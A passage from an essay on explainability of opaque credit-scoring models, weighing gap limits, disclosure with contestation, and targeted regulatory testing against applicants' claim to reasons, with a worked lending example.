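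In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people are morally entitled to demand explanations because they need what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. For this they have to know the rules well enough to plan ahead, and to find and challenge mistakes afterwards. Carla can't do either for her 11 unexplained points, because she doesn't know what to change or where to look for a possible error.

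A legal limit on the gap would protect this interest poorly. We don't know that the gap can't be put into words, and a lender facing a limit of 10% would have an incentive to make the gap look smaller. It could do so by choosing a different measure, as the bail results showed, or by using concept scores that leak. A strict limit would also rule out most human judgment if we measured people by how well a weighted sum reproduces their decisions.

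Defenders of a ban can answer that a regulator should require a simple model, so that there is no surrogate to manipulate. Rudin's version is narrower than the committee's. For certain high-stakes decisions, she would forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker alternative is to have organisations report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems to us a better rule than a limit on the gap, because it takes into account what people would lose without the opaque model. But it doesn't settle what to do when the opaque model is clearly more accurate.

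### Disclosing the gap and allowing a challenge

One could also argue that a lender may use a model with a large gap if it admits the gap and gives people a real chance to contest the decision. The Court gives this view some support by describing the main purpose of the right to information as enabling people to express their views and contest automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European federation of consumer groups, also treats explanations as a means to detect errors, complain and seek redress. If that is what explanations are for, Carla may need only enough information to show that the decision was wrong, rather than a full account of the model.

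However, people can't easily contest a reason that nobody has stated. Carla can correct the debt figure in her file, but she can't argue that an unidentified pattern is irrelevant to whether she will repay. BEUC similarly warns that a right to complain is ineffective without information that people can act on. It wants companies to disclose, without being asked, the data they used and how they reached the specific outcome. Stating only that 30% of the model's variation is unexplained would fall well short of that.

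The best reply is to make the lender responsible for the unexplained part. If the named properties support approval but the model refuses, a loan officer could reconsider the application without seeing the model's score, and the lender would have to approve it unless the officer found a reason she could state. Carla wouldn't have to guess what the model had noticed. If the unexplained part does predict repayment, the lender would lose some accuracy, but only in these cases. The review would be worthless if the officer just looked for a respectable reason to confirm the refusal.

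### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy can matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. If careful trials confirm that an opaque model diagnoses disease more accurately than an interpretable one, insisting on an explanation could harm patients.

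The argument is strongest where the person and the institution want the same thing, as when a patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis. It is weaker in lending, because the lender wants to avoid losses while the applicant wants the loan, or at least fair treatment. A model can serve the lender well by refusing a group that contains many reliable borrowers. An applicant also can't tell from the model's average accuracy whether it was right about her.

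Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess (2021) analyse this conflict of interests in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their economic model, a lender chooses a prediction rule, and a regulator with somewhat different aims can understand only a simplified description of it. They show that requiring rules simple enough for the regulator to understand completely is inefficient if the two sides' aims are close enough and complex rules predict sufficiently better.

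The second result is that a simplified description helps the regulator more when it targets the places where the lender's interests are likely to diverge from the regulator's, such as racial disparities or too many false alarms. Many explanation tools instead try to fit the lender's rule as closely as possible on average, which is generally not best for the regulator.

In our lending example, suppose the model deducts 4 points from everyone in certain postcodes, where half the applicants live, and that living there is unrelated to the other properties. The deduction adds only 4 to a variance of 100. A surrogate that reproduced everything else would have an R² of 0.96 but omit the deduction, which is what a regulator worried about discrimination most needs to know about. A direct test of the postcodes would reveal it, even if the rest of the model stayed opaque.

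Blattner and colleagues also tested their approach on consumer lending data. Complex models that a regulator oversaw with targeted tools did better than simple, transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards. This is a serious objection to banning opaque models, but targeted tools require the regulator to know in advance what to look for. A test for racial disparities won't find a mistake in one applicant's file, and by Vredenburgh's argument that applicant has a claim to reasons even if the system works well overall.

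Targeted testing also needs rules that let regulators act on its findings. Cooley reports that the amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately affected a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. A regulator who found the postcode deduction could no longer rely on that test under Regulation B, so American applicants now depend more on the reasons in their own notices.
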